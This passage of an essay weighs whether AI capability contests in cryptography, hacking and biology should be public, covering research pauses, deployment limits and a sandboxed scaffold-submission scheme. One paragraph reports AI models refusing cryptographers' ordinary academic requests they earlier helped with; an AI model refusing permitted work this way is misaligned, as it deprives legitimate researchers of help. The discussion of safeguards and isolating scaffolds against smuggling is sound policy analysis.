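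The claim that attackers will develop the same methods anyway is convincing when the methods take little work. Imperturbable matched the best AI score at AI vs. Humans after 17 hours of work, so publishing that method gave capable criminals little they couldn't have worked out in a weekend. The claim is much less convincing for the AI Cyber Challenge, where large prizes paid for two years of work that most of the teams probably wouldn't have done otherwise.

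How fast defenders can use the results matters just as much. A planted flaw in a puzzle needs no repair, and the maintainers of a real program can often fix a bug within weeks. Replacing cryptography takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Martin reports that Britain's deadline for its most important systems is the end of 2030. There may be no repair at all for a new way of making a pathogen. On this reasoning, a public contest is easy to justify for puzzles, reasonable for maintained software if the maintainers are told about the flaws first, and very hard to justify for biological weapons.

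The US government has been unwilling to rely on the companies' discretion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, relays reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused their cryptography research at the Trump administration's request, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A pause lowers the risk of theft, but it also stops the separate searches that made it possible to compare the companies' findings.

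Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but warns that restrictions on AI could be a catastrophe for public research in cryptography. Colleagues have told Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, that AI models now refuse their ordinary academic requests, including some the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Academic cryptographers are the people most likely to notice what a company or a spy agency has missed, so these refusals harm the safety of the systems as well as the researchers.

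### Why hacking contests are in between

Hacking contests have most of the advantages of a puzzle, since the organiser can invent the target, authorise attacks on it and check each flag automatically. But hacking skill carries over to real systems far more directly than skill at olympiad problems does, and developers now treat it as dangerous. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The public version of OpenAI's Astra refused most of the requests OpenAI used to test its cyber safeguards.

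In 2025, entrants in a hacking contest could use models close to the best in existence. When the public versions of such models refuse much of the work, a contest starts to measure safeguards as well as ability, as a biology contest would. Half the subject matter of AI vs. Humans was cryptography, so if organisers repeated that contest under the restrictions Grubbs describes, the AI teams might solve fewer challenges than in 2025, even with far stronger models. A government that took the lower score to show a lack of ability would be badly misled.

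One possible compromise, borrowed from Kaggle, is for entrants to submit scaffolds, which a trusted organiser would run on an unrestricted model with hidden tasks, returning only a score. People could contribute ideas without getting access to the model. The organiser would need the developer's consent, and would have to isolate the scaffolds and inspect them for attempts to smuggle out tasks or answers. Entrants would not see the transcripts, which are the most useful tool in elicitation, so many of their agents would probably fail for trivial, easily fixed reasons.
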